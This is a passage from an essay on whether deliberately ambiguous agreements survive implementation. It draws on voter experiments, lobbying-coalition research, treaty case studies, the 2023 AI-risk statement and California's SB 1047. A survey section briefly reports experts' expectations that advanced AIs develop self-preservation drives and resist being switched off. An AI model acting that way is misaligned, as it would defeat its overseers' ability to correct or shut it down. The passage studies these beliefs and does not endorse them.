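The gains in the last two rows are small, and those in contests without party labels could be due to chance. The experiment shows more convincingly that vagueness did little harm. In the contests without party labels, it attracted 39 of the 207 participants it could have attracted and repelled 35 of the 275 it could have repelled.

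Support rose by 5.3 points when a candidate from the participant's own party became vague, but did not change when a candidate from the other party did. That rise rests on few people, since seven participants switched to the vague candidate and one switched away. But participants' guesses about what vague candidates really wanted fit the same pattern. On average, people placed a vague candidate from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range. They placed one from the other party 0.11 of a step further away, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Eisenberg was therefore half right about these voters, who gave their own party's candidates the benefit of the doubt but did not assume the worst of the other party's.

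Risk-averse participants were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate in the contests without parties, as Shepsle's theory predicts. But risk attitudes cannot fully explain the choice. In some contests, the precise candidate held exactly the participant's position, and the vague candidate's range was centred on it. The vague candidate could not be closer to the participant than the precise one, yet a quarter of participants chose the vague candidate even without a party label. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that some of them took vagueness as a sign of flexibility.

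They are careful not to overextend their results. The vague candidates covered three of seven positions, and voters might reject a vaguer one. The descriptions were also neutral, whereas real opponents attack vagueness. Gary Hart did well with vagueness in the 1984 Democratic primaries until Walter Mondale asked him in a debate, "Where's the beef?" *Candidates in the upcoming 2018 US House election* (Cahill 2018) looked at how ambiguity affected voters' feelings about candidates and advised candidates to be clear and consistent.

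### What does not carry over to open letters

The voters in the experiment had to choose one of two candidates, but someone who receives an open letter can decline to sign, and usually compares the letter with no letter. The experiment therefore shows only that vagueness need not put people off, and organisers cannot use it to predict how many signatures a vague letter will get.

An election also ends the vagueness, because the winner takes office and sets a level of spending. Voters who guessed wrong can punish her at the next election. A letter puts nobody in office, however many people sign it, so nobody had the authority to choose between Russell's reading of the prohibition and Tegmark's.

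The participants also knew how vague a candidate was, because they saw the range of positions the candidate might hold. Readers of the words "global priority" see no such range, so they can't rule out a reading they would hate. That may matter to people who sign, because a signature is public, while a vote is normally secret, and others can use a signer's name to support that reading.

Signatories may also be surer of their opinions than ordinary voters, since many people who sign letters about AI have worked on the subject for years. Participants who were extremely sure of their own position were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no party labels, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance. If signatories resemble these participants, vagueness would appeal to them less than the experiment suggests.

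On the other hand, a list of names may affect readers partly as a party label does. A reader who trusts Bengio may assume that the text means what Bengio would mean by it, and one who trusts Altman may assume that it means what Altman would. Both would then be optimistic about the same words, much as the Democrats and Republicans were about their own candidates.

### Do mixed coalitions have more influence?

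A long and varied list of signatories could be worth having even if they disagree, because it might impress people in power. Wiebke Marie Junk, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has studied when this happens. Junk argues in *Signal Rockets in a Crowd* that policymakers in a crowded debate need a quick way to judge what people want. When a business association and a charity that usually quarrel form an alliance, policymakers can infer that a proposal has wide support.

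*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions that had lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom got the policies they wanted. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than coalitions of similar groups on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted few. Junk's explanation is that unlikely partners find it hard to work together, and that outside pressure both gives them a reason to overcome their difficulties and makes policymakers more nervous about a decision without broad support.

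Anyone may comment on a rule that a US federal agency proposes, and organisations often sign comments together. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Maraam Dwidar (2021) analysed jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation, but did not favour coalitions merely for being bipartisan or dominated by business. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, and so did coalitions on rules that attracted little attention.

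Dwidar's result about attention doesn't necessarily contradict Junk's, because it concerns the influence of coalitions in general, while Junk asked when diversity helps. The two studies also looked at different audiences. An official writing a technical rule may have time to read a good comment when nobody else is interested, and has no election to worry about.

It also matters who the partners are. In her dissertation, *Power to the partner*, Dwidar used comments by more than 12,000 organisations and found that joining coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups, but did so for groups representing minorities only if they had more elite partners. By analogy, a few chief executives may have done more for the 2023 sentence than a few hundred additional professors would have.

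The number of supporters seems to matter less than their diversity. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on federal agencies, contains little evidence that such campaigns make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions and other private interests. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* compares two Republican bills from 2017. More organisations opposed the tax bill than supported it, but the opponents represented a narrower range of interests, and the bill passed. The bill to repeal much of President Obama's health care law failed. A wide range of groups opposed it, which may have made it politically easier for senators to vote no. Two bills can't show that diversity made the difference, since Republicans also agreed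 far more about taxes than about health care.

All these comparisons share that weakness to some degree. Organisations choose their partners and their issues, and a trade association and a charity are more likely to join forces over a proposal that already has good prospects. Their coalitions would then win more often even if nobody in government cared who had signed. The research also covers a limited range of places. Of the 80 articles that Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, 41 dealt with the United States and 25 with the European Union.

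A more serious difficulty for AI coalitions is that these studies don't show that a coalition gains influence by becoming more diverse if it has to give up its specific demand to do so. They are mostly about diverse groups that agree on what should happen, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein recommends. Junk could judge whether a coalition succeeded because the coalition wanted a particular policy, and Dwidar could do so because the organisations recommended particular changes to a rule. Nobody could judge in the same way whether a government had adopted "a global priority".

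### An illustration with one hundred people

A made-up example shows how much the extra signatures help when somebody writes a rule. One hundred people are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (no restraint on AI) to 10 (an indefinite ban). Each accepts anything within 2 points of their own position. The organisers can write a precise text at 7, or an open one that people can read as anything from 4 to 8.

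| Text or rule | Condition for support | Positions of supporters | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise text at 7 | It is within 2 points | 5 to 9 | 40 |
| Open text, 4 to 8 | The reading they like best is within 2 points | 2 to 10 | 80 |
| Open text, 4 to 8 | The middle reading, 6, is within 2 points | 4 to 8 | 40 |
| Open text, 4 to 8 | Every reading is within 2 points | 6 only | Almost none |
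| Rule at 7 after the open text | It is within 2 points | 5 to 9 | 40 of the 80 |
| Rule at 7 after the signatories have worked together | It is within 3 points | 4 to 10 | 60 of the 80 |

If everyone relies on their favourite reading, the open text gets 80 signatures, twice as many as a precise text set at 7. But if a rule is then set at 7, only 40 signatories stay, and they are the same people who would have signed the precise text. Of the 40 who leave, the 30 from 2 to 5 find the rule too strict, and the 10 from 9 to 10 find it too weak.

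A rule at 4 would also keep 40 signatories, those from 2 to 6, and a rule at 8 would keep those from 6 to 10. The drafters of either rule could cite the same 80 signatures, although almost nobody would support both.

The figure of 80 assumes that signatories read the open text very optimistically. Voters in the experiment by Tomz and Van Houweling were much less generous. Without party labels, they placed vague candidates near the middle of the range on average. If signatories did the same here, the open text would get no more support than the precise one. Even when the candidate was from their own party, voters shifted their guess by only about a twentieth of the scale. The same shift here would be about half a point and would bring in some 50 signatures. However, signatories may well be more generous than voters, because they can sign a sentence they find acceptable as it stands without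 predicting what anyone will do with it.

In this example, leaving the text open adds 40 signatures but no support for the final rule, unless something changes between signing and implementation. The additional signers might still help get the subject onto a legislature's agenda, which the example leaves out. But a legislator who counted on all 80 signers for the vote on the rule would overestimate its support.

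### What could change between signing and implementation

The most hopeful possibility is that signatories come to trust each other. Suppose the 80 signatories work together for a year and each becomes willing to accept anything within 3 points. A rule at 7 would then keep 60 of them. If the organisers had started with a precise text, the people from 4 to 5 and from 9 to 10 would have stayed away and never developed that trust, so the open text has gained the rule 20 supporters. This gain depends on the signatories working together, which people who sign an open letter need not do.

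New information can move people along the scale without increasing support for a rule. Suppose an accident persuades every signatory to want one point more restraint. A rule at 7 gains the people who started between 4 and 5 but loses those who started between 8 and 9, so it still has 40 supporters. The coalition grows only if the information brings people closer together. Evidence that moved everyone halfway towards 7 would raise support for the rule to 70. But people who had never signed would see the same evidence, so a coalition that had begun with a precise text would also end up with 70 supporters.

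Public pressure could keep signatories in the coalition if leaving looked like breaking a promise. Open wording makes such pressure weaker. A signatory at 3 who opposes the rule can answer that he signed for something nearer 4, and he will be right about what the words allowed. (Whether the people who counted him among the 80 may feel misled is a separate matter.)

Bargaining can win back people who would reject the rule on its own. Those at 4 may object mainly because small companies could not afford to comply, and might accept the rule if it exempted small developers. A signatory at 10 who finds the rule too weak might accept it if legislators had to review it after two years. Each concession may cost the coalition someone else, such as a signatory at 8 who worries about what small developers will build. Bargaining also requires people who can speak for each side. Governments that leave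 a point open in a treaty have diplomats who can return to it later, but the signatories of an open letter have usually not chosen anyone to negotiate for them.

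## What decides whether an ambiguous agreement survives implementation?

Diplomats who leave a point open in a treaty usually expect to return to it, but someone may have to act before then. For example, a politician either takes office or doesn't, and a water pipeline is either open or shut. Implementation turns the text into a rule, a budget or an action that can have only one meaning at a time. An agreement survives implementation, as the term is used here, if the parties still treat it as binding after someone has acted on one reading of the disputed words.

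### Matland's four types

Political scientists first studied implementation inside governments, where officials have to carry out laws that legislators left vague. By the 1990s they had split into two schools. One started from the law and studied why officials departed from it. The other started from the teachers, police officers and social workers who deliver a policy and studied how they interpreted and applied it. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, tried to reconcile the two by sorting policies by their ambiguity and the conflict over them. A policy is ambiguous if its goals or its means are unclear. Conflict is high if the people involved want incompatible things and care strongly about getting them.

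| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Vaccination against smallpox |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Busing pupils to desegregate American schools |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who takes part | Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Community action agencies in the War on Poverty |

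Vaccinating a village against smallpox was a clear task that few people opposed, so success depended on vaccine, staff and money. Busing was just as clear, since a judge ordered a school district to send certain children to certain schools, but many white parents fought the order because they understood what it required. The outcome then depended on whether the court and the federal government could force the district to comply or give it enough incentive to do so.

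When Head Start began in 1965, its planners knew they wanted to help poor children before they started school, but did not know what would help. One centre might focus on health and another on language. Results varied from place to place, which is tolerable in an experiment and even useful if someone compares them.

When people also disagree about the goal, the outcome can depend on which side is stronger locally, as it did with the community action agencies. In 1964 the US Congress required these agencies to work with the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. Some mayors took this to mean a few seats on an advisory board, while some activists took it to mean control of the money. The better-organised side in each city got its way until Congress gave local governments more control over the agencies in 1967. In *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, which examines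 Greek universities, Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016) also expect the strength of local coalitions to settle a bitter conflict over an ambiguous policy, but they expect political power to settle one over a clear policy.

Matland saw ambiguity as something legislators often need to pass a law at all, not as a drafting error. If they make the goals clearer, the people who stand to lose can see it. A policy can therefore change type as officials fill in the details. For example, a symbolic policy becomes a political one once somebody writes down what "participation" means, and the winners under the first arrangement may lose under the second.

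He assumes that the policy exists and that officials have to do something about it. A mayor who disliked community action, for example, could not repeal the law. Parties to a peace agreement or a treaty can withdraw, so his model needs to be supplemented with cases in which the parties could leave.

### Disarmament in Northern Ireland

The Belfast Agreement of 10 April 1998 ended most of a conflict that had killed more than 3,500 people since the late 1960s. It created a regional government in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. One of the nationalist parties was Sinn Féin, the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which still had its weapons.

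All the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums that May and "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

The agreement's wording on IRA disarmament could be read in two ways. David Trimble, who led the Ulster Unionist Party, held that the IRA had to start giving up weapons before Sinn Féin could have ministers, or very soon afterwards. Tony Blair had given him a letter on the day of the agreement saying that disarmament should begin straight away, but the letter was not part of the agreement. Sinn Féin answered that it had promised only to use its influence over a separate organisation, and that its right to ministerial posts came from its voters. It added that the "overall settlement" included police reform and a smaller British military presence, so the IRA did not have to move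 first.

The disagreement kept the new government from taking office for more than a year and a half. In late 1999 an American-led review produced a compromise: Trimble would enter government with Sinn Féin, and the IRA would appoint a representative to the independent disarmament commission, chaired by the Canadian general John de Chastelain. Trimble also gave his party a resignation letter that it could use if the IRA had handed over no weapons by February. The IRA handed over none, and on 11 February 2000 the British minister for Northern Ireland, Peter Mandelson, suspended the government, which had been in office for about ten weeks.

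In May the IRA offered to put its arms "beyond use" and to let two foreign statesmen inspect some of its dumps. Britain restored the government at the end of the month. By then the two-year deadline had passed without the IRA destroying any guns, and the British and Irish governments moved it to June 2001. When that date passed too, Trimble resigned. Britain suspended the government for one day in August and one in September, because each suspension gave the parties six more weeks to replace him.

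Two events abroad then made it harder for the IRA to wait. In August 2001 the Colombian authorities arrested three Irish republicans on suspicion of training guerrillas. After the attacks of 11 September, Irish-American supporters had much less patience with armed groups. The unionist ministers resigned in October. On 23 October de Chastelain's commission confirmed that it had watched the IRA put weapons, ammunition and explosives beyond use, though it did not disclose the quantities. Trimble was back in office two weeks later.

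London suspended Northern Ireland's government for a fourth time in October 2002, after police accused republicans of spying inside it. The IRA finished disarming in September 2005. By then most unionist voters had left Trimble's party for the Democratic Unionists, who had opposed the agreement in 1998. The Democratic Unionists agreed to share power with Sinn Féin, and the suspension ended in May 2007.

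Mitchell (2009) finds in *Cooking the Fudge* that constructive ambiguity helped political progress but did not improve relations between the two communities. He also finds that the main parties responded to the agreement's ambiguities with ambiguous strategies of their own. One ambiguous phrase was "beyond use", which a unionist could take to mean that the IRA had destroyed its weapons and a republican could take to mean that nobody had surrendered them.

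Critics such as James Dingley, who wrote in 2005 while the government was suspended, judged the method more harshly. Their view is understandable, because unionist leaders had told their voters that the IRA would give up its guns, while republican leaders had told theirs that nobody had promised this. When the IRA kept its guns, many unionists concluded that Sinn Féin had cheated them, although Sinn Féin was following its own reading of the agreement.

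A clearer text might well have prevented that resentment, but the parties might not have agreed to it. Sinn Féin would probably have refused to sign if the IRA had to disarm first, and Trimble could hardly have persuaded his party to accept ministers from Sinn Féin with no disarmament at all. The agreement survived, in the sense used here, but Trimble's party, which had taken the risk of signing it, did much worse. Anyone who relies on ambiguity to hold a coalition together should consider what happens to its members separately from whether the agreement survives.

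### Water between Israel and Jordan

Water was the last issue Israel and Jordan resolved in their peace treaty, signed in October 1994. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, reconstruct the bargaining from interviews with negotiators and other sources. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel wanted fixed quantities, partly because it feared that a right could grow with Jordan's needs. They settled on the phrase "rightful allocation", which gave Jordan a word that sounded like "right", while the allocation itself was whatever amount the treaty listed, as Israel wanted.

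The negotiators handled the Sea of Galilee in a similar way. Israel maintained that Jordan had no claim to the lake, but some of the water for Jordan would come from it. They therefore left out the lake's name, wrote that the water would come from the Jordan River just upstream of certain gates, and deliberately did not define "Jordan River".

Both phrases worked well, and Sunstein's theory suggests why. The two governments disagreed about why Jordan should get the water but agreed on how much and from where, so an engineer could open the gates without knowing which government was right. The trouble came from parts of the treaty that also failed to specify what had to be done.

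The water annex to the *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty* (1994) has no rule for a drought. In summer, Israel may pump 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River and Jordan gets the rest, so in a dry year Jordan bears the loss on that river. But Israel must also transfer 20 million cubic metres to Jordan from the Jordan River every summer, with no exception for dry years, so on a literal reading Israel bears the loss there. The two countries also promised to "cooperate in finding sources" for another 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan, without settling who would pay. A joint committee had a year to draw up a plan, which then needed both governments' approval. The committee has three members from each side, and none has a casting vote.

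Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that negotiators left some of these gaps in the treaty intentionally. Some ambiguities let each government describe the treaty differently at home, which reduced domestic opposition. Others were supposed to leave room to adjust the amounts in a crisis without renegotiating.

The first quarrel was over who would pay for desalination plants. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Jordan had expected Israel to pay, while Israel had expected to share the cost. In 1997 Israel agreed to sell Jordan water at about 2.3 cents a cubic metre, when the usual price was between 33 and 55 cents. The two sides still could not agree on the plants, which remained on hold.

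Then the winter rains failed, and by March 1999 the Sea of Galilee held 40 per cent of its usual volume. Israel's water commissioner, Meir Ben-Meir, met his Jordanian counterpart, Dureid Mahasneh, in Jerusalem and told him that Israel would cut Jordan's supply by 40 per cent. Mahasneh walked out after five minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Water Shortage Creates Tension for Israel, Arabs* gives the proposed cut as half.

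Ben-Meir could argue that he was treating Jordan fairly, since Israeli farmers were losing 40 per cent of their water too. Jordan's water minister, Kamel Mahadeen, replied that Jordan also had a drought, had less water to begin with, and was entitled to what the treaty promised. Some Israelis agreed. Yehuda Karon, who managed a collective farm and had lost his wheat, sunflowers and tomatoes, told the Los Angeles Times that Israel should deliver the water even if it did not have enough for itself.

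Jordan's cabinet held a special session. Its parliament called the planned cut a violation of the treaty but voted down a motion to cancel the treaty. Ben-Meir travelled to Jordan, the two sides agreed to put the matter on hold while they looked for a compromise, and an American expert came to help. By most later accounts, Israel eventually supplied most or all of the water.

The negotiators had left the drought question open so that someone could adjust the amounts quietly. Ben-Meir tried to do roughly that, and Jordan took it as a breach. A second study, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler 2008), explains why clarifying a treaty is so much riskier at such a moment. When both the politics and the water supply are unstable, the parties see more at stake than how to divide the water between them. Jordan's new king had taken the throne only a few weeks earlier,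 after his father's death. A concession on water could have made him look weak, and Israel had to consider what the Palestinians might ask for if it accepted the whole loss.

Fischhendler also found that a disagreement left by ambiguity can stay manageable for years and then, past some threshold, quickly turn into a conflict. He thinks there are early signs, and the 1997 quarrel over desalination looks like one, although it is easier to recognise in hindsight. The treaty survived, but Dombrowsky (2003), in *Water Accords in the Middle East Peace Process*, concluded that it had brought slight improvements, slowly and below Jordanian expectations.

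### "Meaningful human control" over weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began to argue that the law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly, no doubt partly because it was hard to argue against. A US Defense Department directive of November 2012 had already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

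Suppose an army sends up a drone that circles over a valley for six hours and attacks any air-defence radar it detects. On a strict reading of "meaningful human control", a person has to approve each target, so the army may not use the drone in this way. On a looser reading, it is enough that an officer chose the valley, the six hours and the type of target, and can call the drone back. On the loosest reading, it is enough that engineers tested the drone thoroughly and the officer who launched it understood what it would do. A government buying the drone and a government campaigning to ban it could therefore both endorse the phrase.

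Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for talks to 2013 and the first three expert meetings to 2014, 2015 and 2016. A more formal group of governmental experts followed. Since 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its task has been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or a set of recommendations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the governments had agreed to consider "some sort of instrument" but not to negotiate anything.

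The experts thus faced two ambiguities, one about what human control requires and one about whether any rule would be binding. They made some progress on the first. A rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", had entered the discussion, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for one or the other. The number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft also rose, from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

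The group's chair reports in a United Nations transcript that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Austrian site news.at, in *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, adds that the 128 states had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which had long been a main point of dispute. They had not decided whether the instrument would be binding.

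That question went to the convention's review conference, which takes place every five years. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. The delegates talked through the night and finished on the morning of 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they agreed to give the experts two more years to develop an instrument, after which the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty, but Russia drew out the proceedings and the United States did not support binding rules, according to a report by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026) that draws on The Guardian.

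Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

Implementation of this agreement has not begun, so the agreement has neither survived it nor failed. After thirteen years of talks, no government has had to give up a weapon because of what "meaningful human control" means. The open wording has helped to keep the major military powers in the talks, but taking part requires very little of them while armies continue to develop and use the weapons.

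Governments that want a treaty can also write one without the states that object. They did this for landmines in 1997, after the same convention had produced only restrictions, and again for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties contain clear bans, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

### Energy and defence in the European Union

In the Geneva talks, a single objecting state can stop an open phrase from becoming a rule, whereas the European Union can sometimes turn such a phrase into a rule over a member's objection. Maya Jegen and Frédéric Mérand used this fact in a 2014 comparison of the EU's energy and defence policies, both of which had begun with vague language.

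For decades the EU had no general power over energy. Some members cared most about cheap electricity, others about reliable gas supplies or the climate. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, could speak of "energy policy" to all of them. It could also use its existing powers over the single market and the environment. Under those powers, a majority of governments could pass a law to open electricity markets, and the European Court of Justice could enforce it against a government that had read "energy policy" differently.

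"European defence" was just as open to interpretation. To some governments it meant a force that could act without the United States, and to others it meant a better contribution to NATO. But sending troops requires unanimity, and the court has almost no say. From 2007 the EU kept battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on standby, and it had never deployed one when Jegen and Mérand published their study.

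They concluded that ambiguity is attractive when governments want different things and the EU's legal powers are weak, but that it can't secure a policy without institutions to support it. The comparison doesn't quite prove this. Governments are more reluctant to give up control of their armies than of their electricity markets, and may have kept strong institutions out of defence for that reason. In that case, the depth of the disagreement would explain both the weak institutions and the idle battlegroups.

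### Five conditions

Five conditions help to explain these outcomes, but the evidence for them is weak. It comes from only three cases and one comparison, which researchers wrote about because they were famous or because something had gone wrong. Researchers seldom study open clauses that never caused trouble, and talks that collapsed over the wording leave no agreement to examine. The conditions also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so it is no surprise that they fit. Testing them properly would require answering the questions below for many new agreements on the day each is signed, then checking what had become of them some years later.

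| Question | Weapons in Northern Ireland | Water for Jordan | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an act due by a date? | Yes, though the parties promised only their influence | Yes, yearly deliveries, but with no rule for drought | Only another report, after two years |
| Do the parties accept someone as interpreter? | On whether the IRA had disarmed, but not on who had to move first | No | No |
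| Can one act satisfy both readings? | Yes, if both sides move at about the same time | Partly, by sharing the loss | Possibly on control, but hardly on whether rules bind |
| Do the parties gain in the meantime? | Yes | Yes | Opponents of a treaty do; supporters gain little |
| Has an outside shock forced the choice? | Yes, in 2001 | Yes, in 1999 | Not yet |

An act is due if the agreement's text names a person or body, something it must do, and a deadline. A deadline brings forward the test of whether the agreement will survive, as a vote on an AI bill does for people who have signed an open letter, but it does not make survival more likely. If nothing is ever due, the parties can stay together for decades because nobody has to do anything. An agreement can also survive a missed deadline, as when the British and Irish governments moved their deadline for disarmament by a year and still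 achieved it in the end.

An interpreter is someone whose reading the parties will follow even when they dislike it. An agreement can be checked for one by seeing whether the text names such a person and whether a party has ever complied with that person's decision against it. De Chastelain could certify that the IRA had put weapons beyond use, and most politicians believed him. Nobody had comparable authority to decide whether Sinn Féin could sit in government before that happened. A decision by one party is a poor substitute for one by an interpreter they have all accepted. When London rushed a law through Parliament in February 2000 giving itself the power to suspend the government, Sinn Féin regarded this as a breach of the agreement.

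It is easier to judge how far apart the readings are if each party lists the acts that would satisfy it. If the lists overlap, someone can take an act that appears on all of them without driving any party away. Trimble and Sinn Féin both said they wanted a government with Sinn Féin in it and an IRA without weapons, but they disagreed about the order, which left room for a sequence of small steps. Israel and Jordan disagreed about an amount, which negotiators can split. It is much harder to find a middle position on whether a rule on weapons is binding.

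Interim benefits hold an agreement together only if the parties would lose future benefits by leaving. In Northern Ireland, more than 400 paramilitary prisoners had been released early by the end of July 2000, and once they were out, the releases gave republicans less reason to make concessions. Ministerial posts remained an incentive because Sinn Féin lost them each time London suspended the power-sharing government. Jordan had a similar reason to keep its treaty with Israel. Much of the water Israel supplied went to households in Amman, and Jordan's parliament would have put that supply at risk by cancelling the treaty.

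A shock is an event that neither party arranged and that makes it impossible or much harder to carry on as before. Its effect on the agreement depends on how it affects the party that has to give way. The arrests in Colombia and the attacks of 11 September helped the agreement by making it harder for the IRA to keep refusing. The drought made it harder for Israel to deliver the water and for Jordan to go without it, so both governments had less to offer each other just when they needed a compromise. They were lucky that the dispute was over an amount of water and that neither wanted to lose the peace treaty over it.

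## What happened when the signatories of 2023 faced a bill?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against a catastrophe. Several signatories of the one-sentence statement of May 2023, or the companies they ran, now had to decide whether to support a particular law. Interviews with signatories of the earlier pause letter had already given reason to doubt that the statement's signatories would agree.

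### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

In spring 2023, two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, including nearly all of those from MIT, to ask why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, among them retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of them had signed hoping for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw from the main names on it that it might have a public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others, such as the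 neuroethicist Peter Reiner, did like the idea of a pause. Reiner thought it would give everybody a chance to breathe.

The signatories interviewed all thought AI development was moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Judging by the interviews, the pause letter looks much less like an incompletely theorized agreement than its wording suggests. Vardi and Baeza-Yates disagreed with Reiner about the pause but agreed with him that the letter was worth signing.

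Few signatories shared the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They talked about misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, people growing too attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and the power of a handful of companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poorer countries.

They also wanted different remedies. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to examine a model's training data but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted to limit public access to the largest models. Andrew Barto, who later signed the one-sentence statement too, wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high.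 A law that satisfied Koppel would have stopped work that Perilli wanted OpenAI to continue.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it is not peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and signatories with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves. The interviews show that people with very different views signed the letter, but they can't show how common each view was among its tens of thousands of signatories.

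### Experts who agree that others should be concerned

A later survey found a similar pattern among experts in general, whether or not they had signed anything. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports the answers of 111 people, about a tenth of the 1,090 who received the questionnaire by email. Most were academics, and only about one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these six. ("AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

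| Statement, in brief | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

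The shares for "should be concerned" and "generally overstate" add up to 120 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that a risk deserves more work from engineers and less dramatic newspaper coverage. General expressions of concern, including the phrase "global priority" in the 2023 sentence, therefore reveal little about how large a person thinks the danger is.

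Field found that the answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool its owners can control, and tended to want AGI sooner. The other expected AI to become an agent nobody can control, and wanted more caution.

Field suggests that part of the difference may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew about it, 15 per cent believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

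The evidence for this explanation is rather weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field had each participant read a short text, in some cases by a prominent researcher who takes the risk seriously, and their opinions barely changed.

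Differences like these affect what people want from a law. Someone who believes engineers can always switch an AI off will see a legal duty to build an off switch as harmless but unnecessary, while someone who expects an advanced AI to resist being switched off may support the same duty but think it far from enough.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, TIME reported. One of its co-sponsors was the CAIS Action Fund, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The fund is the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement. The organisers, who had kept specific measures out of the statement, were now asking legislators to enact several.

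The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Probably no model on sale at the time exceeded both thresholds. The bill also covered models made by giving such a model substantial further training at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer's duties depended on the stage of the work:

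- Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model and under what conditions it would shut the model down.

- Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records of the tests that would let others repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

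- Every year from 2026, an outside auditor had to check whether the developer was complying. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement for the state's Attorney General, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, the limits were 10 million and 30 million dollars. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

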